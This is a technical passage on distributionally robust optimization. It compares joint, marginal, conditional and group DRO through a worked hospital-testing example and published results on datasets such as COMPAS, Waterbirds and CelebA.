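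One of Duchi and Namkoong's experiments created such a conflict with images of digits, most of them handwritten and a few typewritten. The classifier received no information about which were which. When typewritten digits made up 1% of the training data, robust training lowered the error rate on typewritten digits from 6.0% to 5.2%, and on typewritten nines, which were especially hard, from 10.7% to 5.8%. The error rate on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the training data contained no typewritten digits, robust training lowered the error rate on typewritten nines but raised it on typewritten sixes, from 35.6% to 38.4%.

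### The worst half of the hospital's patients

The hospital's model misclassifies 25% of patients. With s = 0.5, the worst case can double the weight of any patient. It doubles the weight of every misclassified patient, so the worst-case risk is 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. The dual gives the same value, since the best threshold is η = 0, where the expression equals 0.25/0.5 + 0.

Errors make up half of this worst-case distribution. Sick patients without a test account for 30% of it, sick patients with a negative test for 14%, and healthy patients with a positive test for 6%. The other half can be any mixture of correctly classified patients in which no weight exceeds 2. But no such mixture describes a hospital whose test works as before. With 14% sick patients who test negative, a detection rate of 80% would require 56% who test positive, and only 50% is left. If the remaining half is filled in proportion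 to the original data, the test detects the disease in 57% of the sick patients it is used on and raises a false alarm for 43% of the healthy ones, rates that a change in whom doctors test could not produce.

A smaller set still has this problem. At s = 0.6, which is just enough to include the shortage, the worst-case risk is 0.25/0.6 = 0.42. For a χ²-ball and a model with error rate e, the worst-case risk is e + √(2ρe(1 − e)) until it reaches 1, so the radius of 0.095 gives 0.25 + √(0.19 × 0.1875) = 0.44. The actual error rate in the shortage is 0.31. Both sets give valid bounds, but much of their worst-case risk comes from a deterioration of the laboratory that nobody expects.

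### Noisy labels and neglected groups

The dual depends on X and Y only through the loss, so two models with the same loss distribution have the same worst-case risk under joint DRO, regardless of which patients have high losses.

Suppose two hospitals each measure an error rate of 10%. At the first, the model is always right, but clerks have recorded a random tenth of the diagnoses wrongly. At the second, the records are correct, but the model fails for half of the patients at one clinic, which treats 20% of all patients. With s = 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.1/0.2 = 0.50 at both hospitals. At the second, this is the error rate that the clinic's patients experience. At the first, every group defined by covariates has an expected loss of 0.1, and the worst-case figure comes entirely from clerical mistakes. Duchi and colleagues distinguish a high expected loss from a high observed loss, which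 may result from random noise, and joint DRO protects against both.

In training, the same property gives bad records a large influence on the estimate. Suppose a researcher estimates a typical blood pressure under squared loss from readings that range from 90 to 150, with s so small that the worst case can consist of one record. The estimate that minimises the worst-case loss is the midpoint, 120. If someone types 1300 instead of 130, the estimate becomes (90 + 1300)/2 = 695.

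*Contextures* (2025) describes a remedy called DORO, which modifies the worst-case risk to avoid potential outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Even with a better algorithm, a filter that uses only the losses cannot distinguish the clerks' mistakes from the clinic's patients, so it may remove the people whom DRO was supposed to protect. The analyst needs other information, such as a second reading of the doubtful diagnoses.

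### Why joint DRO does not change the best classifier

Both hospitals had the same worst-case risk because they had the same error rate, and with the 0-1 loss nothing else matters. For a model with error rate e, the worst-case risk over subpopulations of share s is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{e}{s},\, 1\right).$$

No weight exceeds 1/s, so errors can make up at most e/s of the worst case, and never more than all of it. If e is at most s, we can reach this bound by giving every error a weight of 1/s and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the correct cases. If e is greater than s, we can reach it by giving every error a weight of 1/e, which is below 1/s, and every correct case a weight of zero.

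The formula never decreases as e grows, so a classifier with more errors on the training distribution never has a lower worst-case risk. If some classifier has an error rate below s, the classifiers with the lowest worst-case risk are exactly those with the lowest ordinary error rate. If none does, every classifier has a worst-case risk of 1. In the hospital, the rule that predicts "sick" whenever a doctor has ordered a test was the best choice against the three testing policies. Under joint DRO with s = 0.5, its worst-case risk is 0.30/0.5 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the original model, so joint DRO does not select the one rule that is insensitive to the testing policy.

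Hu, Niu and colleagues proved the general result for f-divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016). Averaging the weights of all errors, and separately those of all correct cases, leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. The worst-case risk therefore depends only on the error rate, and Hu and colleagues show that it strictly increases with the error rate until the risk reaches 1. A developer who uses this worst-case error rate to choose between models or settings will make the same choice as one who uses the ordinary error rate.

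The theorem requires the 0-1 loss, a fixed prediction for each input, and a set in which the weight of each case can vary freely. Relaxing any of these conditions can change the conclusion.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) allows predictions to be random instead of fixed. It considers five models that are each right 90% of the time, with at most one wrong on any given case. Each model alone has a worst-case risk of 1 at s = 0.1. Picking a model at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the worst-case risk to 0.2, because no case has an expected loss above 0.2. A hospital might hesitate to use this method, since two patients with identical records could get different predictions.

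Hu and colleagues propose restricting the weights so that only the frequencies of categories chosen by the user may change. An error then can't become more common unless the correct cases in its category do too.

### What changes with a surrogate loss

Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss, because it gives no gradient. They use a surrogate such as the log loss, which is −log of the probability that the model assigned to the true label. With a surrogate, the formula no longer applies and joint DRO can produce a different model, although the difference may be of little use.

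Hu and colleagues first consider an ideal case in which f is differentiable, the distribution P is known and the model can represent any function. For the usual surrogate losses, including the log loss, the robust classifier and the best classifier for the training distribution then make the same predictions on all inputs that the worst-case distribution includes.

In the hospital example, ordinary training would give a 90% chance of disease after a positive test, a 63% chance of health after a negative test and a 70% chance of health after no test. With the subpopulation set at s = 0.6, joint DRO replaces all three figures with 1 − 0.25/0.6 = 58%. Every correct prediction then has a loss of −log 0.58 = 0.54 and every wrong one a loss of 0.87, so the worst case increases the share of errors to its maximum of 42%. One such worst-case distribution has errors for exactly 42% of the patients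 in each column of the table, and no other probabilities have a lower expected loss against it. The predicted labels are the same as before, but a doctor can no longer tell from the probabilities that a positive test is much stronger evidence than a missing one. At s = 0.5, the model gives everyone a 50% chance of disease.

Real models are limited and have finite data. For binary classification, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of robust training (a solution it can converge to) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts relatively more emphasis on the cases with the highest losses. This can help if those cases belong to a neglected group, as with the typewritten nines, but it can do harm if they are outliers. In their tests with linear models and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, joint DRO had a higher average error rate than ordinary training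 on all eight datasets. By their theorem, its worst-case error rate cannot have been lower either.

A very flexible model poses the opposite problem. Zhai and colleagues note that a neural network may classify every training case correctly, so that all the losses are close to zero. Reweighting them then makes almost no difference. *Contextures* reports that DRO needs strong regularisation, early stopping or a different loss function to produce a model that differs much from the one ordinary training gives.

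### Wasserstein sets

All the sets so far only reweight existing cases. A Wasserstein set also allows new cases, but limits how far probability can move on average from one case to another. Hu and colleagues note that such sets can protect a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. According to Duchi and Namkoong, most guarantees for Wasserstein sets assume a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. These guarantees therefore concern overfitting more than a lasting shift.

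The analyst chooses the cost of each move and can set the cost of changing a label to infinity, which fixes P(Y). Duchi and colleagues write that such sets also allow shifts in the marginal distribution of X. P(X) can change, but the sets are not marginal in the sense of holding P(Y | X) fixed. A case that moves from x to x′ keeps its label, so P(Y | X) can change too.

For example, suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients, all of them sick, move from "tested, positive" to "not tested". Half of all patients are still sick. But sick untested patients now make up 25% of all patients and healthy untested patients 35%, so the probability of disease among the untested rises from 0.30 to 0.25/0.60 = 0.42. A marginal shift that moved the same number of patients between these columns would leave that probability at 0.30 but lower the prevalence of the disease from 50% to 44%. In the earlier factorisation,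 forbidding label changes gives a conditional set with Z = Y and W = X.

The two kinds of set treat P(Y | X) the same way only if nearby inputs always have the same label. That is plausible for a photograph with a few altered pixels but false in the hospital. There it is useful for the label to move with the patient, because a sick patient who misses a test in a shortage is still sick. If moving a patient between columns counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.20 is enough to include the shortage, in which 10% of all patients are sick people who lose their test and another 10% are healthy people who lose theirs. But the same radius also allows 20% of all patients to change from sick with a positive test to sick with a negative one, which would raise the error rate to 0.45.

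### When joint DRO is the right choice

Joint DRO is a sensible first check on a finished model because it needs only the losses, not an account of how the data arose. A model with an error rate of 2% has a worst-case error rate of 10% at s = 0.2. If the hospital can accept that rate, it doesn't need a narrower set for shifts of that size. If it can't, the joint bound is inconclusive, because the worst case may be one that no real process would produce.

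A joint set is also the right choice when the group at risk differs in something the records lack. In the earlier example of re-offending, a joint set with s = 0.25 contains the quarter of people who have no stable income, even though the data do not record income. A marginal set over the type of offence does not contain this group.

The case for training against any change in the joint distribution is strongest when the loss is graded and is the one that matters in use, as in forecasting a quantity. Large errors are then worse than small ones, and Hu and colleagues agree that robust training can protect against a shift, provided the data have no outliers. The labels should also be reliable. If X determines Y completely, the worst-case distribution cannot give extra weight to noisy labels, so the joint and marginal worst-case risks are equal for the same s.

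## Protecting against a change in the covariates, groups or classes alone

In joint DRO, the worst case gives more weight to patients with high losses, whether those losses come from clerical errors or from a clinic where the model fails. In marginal DRO, the weights depend only on the covariates. The worst case can make any type of patient more common, but within each type, the proportions of correctly classified and misclassified patients must stay as they are in the data.

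Duchi and colleagues let P(X) change to any subpopulation Q of share at least s. Because P(Y | X) stays fixed, the expected loss depends on the model only through the conditional risk r(x) = E[ℓ | X = x]. The worst-case risk is the CVaR of this conditional risk, and the dual from joint DRO applies with r(X) in place of the loss:

$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}[r(X)] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(r(X)-\eta)_+] + \eta\right\}.$$

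In the hospital, X has three values. The model is wrong for 0.03/0.31 = 10% of the patients with a positive test, 0.07/0.19 = 37% of those with a negative test and 30% of those without a test. With s = 0.5, the worst case takes all the patients with a negative test, who have a mass of 0.19, and fills the remaining 0.31 with untested patients:

(0.07 + 0.31 × 0.30) / 0.5 = 0.326.

The dual gives the same value at η = 0.30, namely 0.19 × (0.368 − 0.30)/0.5 + 0.30. Joint DRO gave 0.50 for the same s.

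The lower, marginal bound holds only if P(Y | X) stays fixed, and a change in testing alters P(Y | X). When doctors became more reluctant to test in the earlier example, no patient's weight rose by a factor of more than 1.79, which is within the limit of 2 for s = 0.5. The error rate still rose to 0.329, slightly above the marginal bound.

### Why the marginal risk is never higher than the joint risk

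Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The function (a)₊ is convex, so for every threshold η and every x,

$$(r(x)-\eta)_+ \le \mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+ \mid X=x].$$

Averaging over X and then minimising over η gives the marginal risk on the left and the joint risk on the right. These risks are equal if X determines the loss. They can differ when cases with the same X have losses on both sides of η. With η = 0.30, for example, the hospital's untested patients contribute nothing to the marginal formula, because their conditional risk is 0.30. In the joint formula they contribute 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 per patient, because 30% of them have a loss of 1.

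Because of this difference, marginal DRO can distinguish the two hospitals that joint DRO could not. At the hospital with the careless clerks, every type of patient has a conditional risk of 0.10, so the marginal worst-case risk is 0.10 for any s. At the hospital whose model fails at one clinic, the marginal worst-case risk is still 0.50 for s = 0.2, provided that X includes the clinic.

Marginal DRO may still leave the choice of model unchanged. In the hospital, predicting the more likely label in each column gives the lowest possible conditional risk for every X, so no change in P(X) can make another rule better. The same is true of any model flexible enough to make the best prediction at every X. Marginal DRO matters when the model is too simple or there are too few data to do that, and a better fit for some cases means a worse fit for others.

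### A regression with a noisy majority

Duchi and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a model that predicts Y as θX, with absolute error as the loss. In 85% of cases, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y equals X plus standard normal noise. In the other 15%, X is uniform between −1 and 0, and Y equals −X exactly. The best slope θ is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

On the minority, the average loss is (1 + θ)/2. On the majority it is at least 0.80, the mean absolute value of the noise, whatever the slope. One can calculate the slope that each method chooses when it knows the distribution and both DRO methods use s = 0.15:

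| Training | Slope θ | Average loss, minority | Average loss, majority | Marginal worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Joint DRO | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Marginal DRO | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Joint DRO makes the minority slightly worse off than ordinary training does, because only about 13% of the 15% of cases with the highest loss under the ordinary model belong to the minority. The rest are mostly majority cases with a large noise term. Of the 15% of cases with the highest conditional risk, half belong to the minority. Joint DRO also puts the worst-case risk of the ordinary model at 1.87, far above the 1.04 that a change in P(X) alone could produce.

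According to the paper, ordinary training fits a slope of 1, and a slope near 0 gives both groups about the same loss. But the distribution the paper specifies gives the milder contrast shown in the table. At a slope of 0, the average loss is 0.50 for the minority and 0.92 for the majority.

### Estimating the conditional risk from repeated labels

In the hospital example, many patients share each value of X, so an average within each column estimates the conditional risk. Real records may contain age, weight and dozens of measurements, and then no two patients have the same X. The average for each patient is then just that patient's observed loss, and using it in the formula gives joint DRO again.

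If the analyst can obtain several labels for the same X, the problem has a simple solution. One draws n covariate vectors, collects m independent labels for each, averages the m losses and computes the CVaR of the averages. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{M}{s\sqrt{\min(m,n)}}.$$

The smaller of the two numbers limits the estimate's accuracy, so having a million patients doesn't help if each has only one label. Suppose the hospital with the careless clerks had m independent clerks record every diagnosis again, each wrong a tenth of the time. With s = 0.2 and very many patients, the estimated worst-case risk would be 0.50 for m = 1, about 0.24 for m = 10 and about 0.14 for m = 100, compared with a true value of 0.10. The estimates are too high because the worst fifth includes patients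 whose records happened to contain more mistakes than average.

Repeated labels are realistic when people annotate photographs or sentences, but impossible for most medical outcomes, because a patient either develops the disease or doesn't.

### Estimating it from similar cases

The other remedy assumes that similar cases have similar conditional risks. It starts from an identity that removes the conditional risk from the formula:

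$$\mathbb{E}[(r(X)-\eta)_+] = \sup_{h:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]} \mathbb{E}[h(X)(\ell-\eta)].$$

The function h assigns each value of X a weight between 0 and 1. The best h is 1 where the conditional risk exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. Since h depends only on X, it cannot single out the misclassified patients among those with the same covariates. But if every record has a different X, an unrestricted h can weight each record separately, which again gives joint DRO. The estimator therefore requires h to change gradually with X, so that similar patients have similar weights.

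Duchi and colleagues compared three families of such functions in simulations. The performance of a kernel-based family degraded least as the number of covariates grew, but its losses were higher overall. The other two families, which limit how quickly h can change, did about equally well when training and testing used the same share. Only one of them remained reliable when training used s = 0.15 and testing used the worst 5%.

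This version measures the excess over η by a p-norm, (E[(r(X) − η)₊ᵖ])^(1/p), with p above 1 and at most 2. The norm is never smaller than the plain average, so the result is an upper bound on the marginal worst-case risk. For p = 2 and n records with losses ℓᵢ, the sample version of the norm is the minimum over non-negative numbers Bᵢⱼ of

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2\right)^{1/2}+\frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|X_i-X_j\|\,B_{ij}.$$

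The transport variable Bᵢⱼ is the amount of loss that the procedure moves from record i to record j, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. L limits how quickly the conditional risk may change with X, and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose one patient has a high loss and several very similar patients have low ones. The high loss is probably noise, and the penalty for moving it to the similar patients is small, so little of it remains above the threshold. If the model fails for all of these patients, the procedure would have to move the loss to distant records, so most of it stays.

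Training divides this quantity by s, adds η, and minimises the result jointly over the model, η and the transport variables. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in the model's parameters. It is also large, since 10,000 records form 100 million pairs.

In practice, the analyst can treat the ratio L/ε as a single setting and tune it on held-out data. As the ratio grows, the penalty on transport drives all Bᵢⱼ to zero and the procedure becomes joint DRO. When the ratio is zero, transport carries no penalty and the procedure reduces to ordinary training. The assumed smoothness therefore determines how much of the variation in losses the method treats as noise.

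The guarantee is weak when there are many covariates. With d covariates, the trained model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable value of the p-norm bound by a term of order

$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)},$$

plus a small term that depends on ε. For p = 2 and d = 10, halving the sampling term takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data. For p = 1.5 it takes about four million times as much. A value of p near 1 makes the upper bound tighter but harder to estimate, and in the simulations p = 2 worked best. A different result is less discouraging. The computed value is, with high probability, an upper bound on the worst-case risk up to an error of order n^(−1/4), whatever the number of covariates.

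The simulations also suggest that the first rate is pessimistic. The setup was the regression example with extra irrelevant covariates, with s = 0.3 in training and loss measured on the worst 5% of cases. With up to ten covariates, marginal DRO was clearly better than ordinary training and joint DRO from about 500 records, but with 50 covariates it needed more than 1,000. In a test with other group sizes, its loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model trained with knowledge of the two groups. However, tuning L/ε used 1,000 extra cases with 100 labels each, which few users would have.

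### Three experiments with real data

The fairest test of marginal DRO uses data with repeated labels, because an evaluator can then measure the conditional risk directly. Duchi and colleagues used word pairs that 13 people had each rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The model predicted the rating from a numerical representation of each pair. The training data contained 1,989 individual ratings, treated as separate cases, and both DRO methods used s = 0.3. They compared each prediction with the pair's average rating, so that disagreement among raters did not count as error. They then examined the worst groups of pairs, from 1% of the data upwards.

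All methods had a low average error. But on about the worst 5% of the pairs, ordinary training was hardly better than random prediction. Joint DRO reduced the error there by almost half, and marginal DRO reduced it further.

In another experiment, the researchers trained linear models to predict quality scores from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. The theory does not cover this shift, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, and their chemistry is likely to differ. Marginal DRO with s = 0.15 still had a lower loss than both alternatives, on all white wines together and on the worst groups of every size, for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300. This is encouraging, but a single pair of wine types is little evidence of when the method will work outside its assumptions.

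The third dataset, COMPAS, records whether people committed another crime after release. The researchers trained linear classifiers with s = 0.4 and divided the test data by seven yes-or-no attributes, such as being young or being Black. For each attribute, they reported the higher of the two groups' error rates, averaged over 100 random train-test splits.

| Attribute | Ordinary training, error rate | Joint DRO, change | Marginal DRO, change |
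|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

The changes are in percentage points, for the better of two versions of joint DRO and the better of two smoothness settings for marginal DRO. The intervals around the marginal DRO changes extend about one point on either side, so marginal DRO brought small gains for six attributes and none for the split with the highest error rate. The paper's text reports the largest gain, 3%, for the split between young and old, but its table does not support this. The damage from joint DRO is much larger than these gains. Whether a person offends again depends partly on chance, so a method that concentrates on the highest observed losses puts much of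 its weight on outcomes that were due to chance.

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the marginal idea when unlabelled cases from the new site are available. These cases give some information about the new P(X) but none about the new outcomes. The worst case therefore moves weight towards covariates with a high conditional risk, using the old P(Y | X) for the labels, and a separate term allows for a change in P(Y | X).

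### Other variables in place of X

The same dual works when only one covariate, a group label or Y itself may shift. The conditional risk is then the expected loss given that variable. The table gives the hospital's worst-case risk at s = 0.5 for several choices of the variable.

| What may shift | What stays fixed | What the training records must contain | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test order | Disease and result, given the order | The test order | 0.30 |
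| All covariates (order and result) | P(Y \| X) | All covariates, with repeated labels or similar cases | 0.326 |
| Disease | P(X \| Y) | The class, which is the label itself | 0.44 |
| Groups by disease and test order | The result, given the group | The group of every case | 0.44 |
| Everything | Nothing | Only the losses | 0.50 |

All rows also require the outcome, because the loss cannot be computed without it. For the test order, the worst half is the untested patients, 30% of whom the model gets wrong; for the disease, it is the sick patients, and the model misses 0.22/0.50 = 44% of them. By Jensen's inequality, adding a variable to those that may shift can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it. If a variable has few values, the analyst can estimate its conditional risk with simple averages, without any assumption about similar cases.

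The low figure for the test order may not hold under a new testing policy, because it depends on the assumption that 30% of untested patients are sick under any policy.

The choice of variable can also change which model is best. The rule that predicts "sick" whenever a doctor has ordered a test is wrong for 30% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so its worst-case risk under a shift in the disease is 0.30, compared with 0.44 for the original model. Under a shift in the covariates, the original model is better, because the other rule is wrong for 63% of patients with a negative result.

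### Choosing the variables on causal grounds

Singh and colleagues use the selection diagrams described earlier to choose which variables may shift. Their method, RISe, lets only the variables marked in the diagram shift, and only by a limited amount. Under the conditions that make this a marginal set, they can use the smoothness-based estimator. The records must contain the marked variables.

Singh and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the covariates were one cause and one effect of the outcome, and only the distribution of the cause shifted. All models were linear, although the true relation was curved. Ordinary training did best when the shift was small, but its error grew with the shift. Among the DRO models, joint DRO had the highest error, the model that let both covariates shift had a lower error, and the model that let only the cause shift had the lowest. In theory, such a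 shift should not affect a model that uses the cause as its only input, but that model's error also grew, because a straight line could not represent the relation. Singh and colleagues tuned every method separately for each test distribution, which is impossible in practice, so the results compare the methods at their best.

DRO that allows only the covariates to shift has also been used to evaluate treatment policies from records collected under other policies. One policy, based on data from 5,528 patients, set doses of the blood thinner warfarin and was less accurate for patients whose race was not recorded. As the share of these patients grew, joint DRO's estimates of the policy's accuracy had a mean squared error of about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for estimates that assumed no shift. Estimates that allowed only patient characteristics to shift were closer to the policy's true accuracy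 than either.

In a simulation of sepsis treatment, death scored −1 and discharge +1. A policy's estimated value was −0.04 without any shift, −0.94 when the shift could affect how every part of the patient's state changes, and −0.66 when it could affect only how glucose levels change. The last estimate is less pessimistic than the second, but the experiment did not compare it with the policy's true value after a shift, so it could be too high or too low.

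### Classes with changing frequencies

Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but P(X | Y) stays fixed. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car's camera that detects vehicles and pedestrians, whose proportions change as the car drives through a city. Such a shift can greatly increase the error of a model with many classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard network had an average error rate of about 24%, but about 80% for some classes.

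Minimising the loss of the worst class protects against an extreme shift in which every example belongs to one class. If no class may exceed a share of 1/k, the worst case becomes the average of the k highest class losses. Zhang and colleagues instead allow all class distributions within a Kullback-Leibler ball around the training distribution. Their algorithm alternates between updating the network and updating the class weights. It multiplies each example's influence by the ratio of its class's current weight to that class's training frequency. Classes with a high loss gain weight, and if the weights leave the ball, the update pulls them back towards the training frequencies.

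To test the result, the researchers looked for the class frequencies that would raise each model's validation error most, within a given divergence. Their method reduced this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The reduction was about 8 points on the training data, so most of the gain did not carry over to new images. A radius of 0.1 worked best, as smaller radii had less effect and larger ones made training unstable. The radius did not correspond to the size of the shift that the trained model could withstand.

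The researchers also tried finding the worst class frequencies once and then training on them, which might seem simpler. The error on hard classes did not fall in the same way, and performance on easy classes became much worse. They suspect that the network trains poorly if it has to learn difficult patterns from the start.

### Known groups

Group DRO replaces the classes with any groups the analyst can name, and keeps P(X, Y | group) fixed. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) allows every mixture of the groups, without a lower limit s. The expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. An analyst who considers this too extreme can restore the limit and use the CVaR of the group losses. Training requires the group label of every case, but the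 trained model doesn't use it.

The groups often combine the label with an attribute that misleads the model. In Waterbirds, a constructed dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The four groups are the combinations of bird and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Such groups permit changes that marginal DRO over X excludes. If waterbirds on land become more common, a land background is weaker evidence of a landbird, so P(Y | X) changes for a model that relies on the background.

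Grouping the hospital's patients by disease and test order also permits this, and the set contains the shortage. But without a limit on the share, the set also contains a hospital where every patient is sick and untested, and the model's error rate there is 100%. If the model predicted "sick" for untested patients instead, its error rate would be 100% in a hospital where every patient is healthy and untested. Every fixed rule therefore has a worst-case risk of 1 over this set, so worst-case risk gives no reason to choose one rule over another.

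Sagawa and colleagues also had this problem with very flexible models. Their networks, trained to convergence with the usual settings, classified almost every training case correctly, which left group DRO little to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the misleading attribute, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

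The remedy was to combine group DRO with regularisation, either a much stronger penalty on large parameters or early stopping. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 25.0% for ordinary training and 88.3% for group DRO, so regularisation alone did not help. Regularisation prevented the network from fitting every training example, and group DRO prevented the poorly fitted examples from coming mainly from one group.

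Small groups lose more accuracy on new data, so a further adjustment adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The researchers then tuned three methods over the same range of penalties and training times. Reweighting gives every group the same fixed total weight. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the misleading attribute is the presence of words such as "never".

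| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary training. Simple reweighting also achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, reweighting put too much emphasis on a rare group and harmed others, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training as the group losses change. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues give a small counterexample for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

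### Groups that change internally

Group DRO assumes that the training cases of each group represent that group in deployment. This is doubtful for a group as small as the 56 images of waterbirds on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore also lets the distribution within each group change. Its ambiguity set contains all mixtures of distributions Q₁, …, Qₘ, where each Qᵢ lies within a Wasserstein ball around the training distribution of group i.

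The method uses a strict version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far each case can move, rather than the average movement. It measures distance in the network's last internal layer, so two images are close if the network represents them similarly. No case may change its label. The radius for a group with n training cases is ε/√n, so a group of 100 images has ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. In each training step, the algorithm shifts an image's internal representation, within the radius, in the direction that raises the loss. It then updates the group weights, as in group DRO, and finally the network.

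The usual benchmarks cannot show whether this helps, because their training and test images of each group come from the same source. Jo and colleagues made the smallest group differ between training and test in three datasets. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated the group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the group's training images showed only waterfowl and its test images only seabirds. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images.

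| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Coloured digits, changed | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, changed | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, changed | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The two methods are almost equal on the original data. The gain of 12 points on the changed CelebA data is the clearest evidence for the hierarchical set, since group DRO's results on the digits varied widely between runs. Accuracy is higher on the changed Waterbirds data because three species are mislabelled in the original. After correcting the labels, Jo and colleagues measured 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for their method on the original data, so both do lose accuracy when the birds change. Even with the hierarchical set, the CelebA model's accuracy in its worst group fell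 by 18 points when the people wore glasses.

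## Protecting against a change in policy, such as who is tested

Group DRO over disease and test order can represent the hospital's shortage, but it also lets the proportion of sick patients change, even though testing policy cannot affect it. Conditional DRO keeps that proportion fixed.

### A separate worst case for each value of Z

Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the shifted population by a selection function h(W, Z) with values between 0 and 1. It gives the fraction of records with particular values of W and Z that enter the worst-case subpopulation. With the conditional risk r(W, Z) = E[ℓ | W, Z], the worst-case risk is

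$$R = \sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\,r(W,Z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=s.$$

The constraint on h takes the same fraction s of the records at every value of Z, so P(Z) stays as it is in the data. If h only had to average s over the whole dataset, this would be marginal DRO over W and Z together.

The problem therefore splits into one marginal problem for each value of Z, each with its own threshold η(Z):

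$$R = \inf_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{1}{s}\,(r(W,Z)-\eta(Z))_+ + \eta(Z)\right].$$

The worst-case risk is the average over Z of the CVaRs of the conditional risk within each value of Z.

With Z = Y and W = O, the hospital's model is wrong for every sick patient without a test, for 20% of the patients with a test, whether sick or healthy, and for no healthy patient without a test. Let s = 0.5. Among the sick, the worst half contains all the untested patients, who make up 30% of the sick, and another 20% from those with a test. Among the healthy, it contains all the patients with a test, who make up 30%, and another 20% from those without one. In the resulting population, doctors test 40% of the sick instead of 70%, and 60% of the healthy instead of 30%. The error rate is

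0.5 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) + 0.5 × (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40.

The thresholds are 0.2 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. The dual gives 0.3 × 0.8/0.5 + 0.2 = 0.68 for the sick and 0.3 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.12 for the healthy, which again average 0.40.

Half of all patients still get a test, so counting tests would not reveal the change. But 30% of all patients are now sick and untested, and 20% are healthy and untested. The probability that an untested patient is sick has therefore risen from 0.30 to 0.60, while the model still predicts "healthy" for every untested patient.

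At s = 0.6, which is just enough to include the shortage, the worst-case risk is 0.35, compared with 0.42 under joint DRO. The actual error rate in the shortage is 0.31, and the four-point gap between this and the worst-case risk of 0.35 comes entirely from false alarms. Half of the sick go untested in both cases, but doctors test only 10% of the healthy in the shortage, compared with 50% in the worst case.

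### How the policy set relates to the others

A change in P(O | Y) weights each patient only by disease and whether a test was ordered, so it also belongs to the marginal set over those two variables, which lies within the joint set. The worst-case risk therefore never falls when moving from a smaller of these three sets to a larger one. The set that lets P(X) change is not part of this nesting.

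| What may shift, s = 0.5 | Worst-case risk | Sick patients in the worst case | Positive results among sick patients with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(O \| Y), the testing policy | 0.40 | 50% | 80% |
| P(O, Y), disease and test order | 0.44 | At least 70% | 80% |
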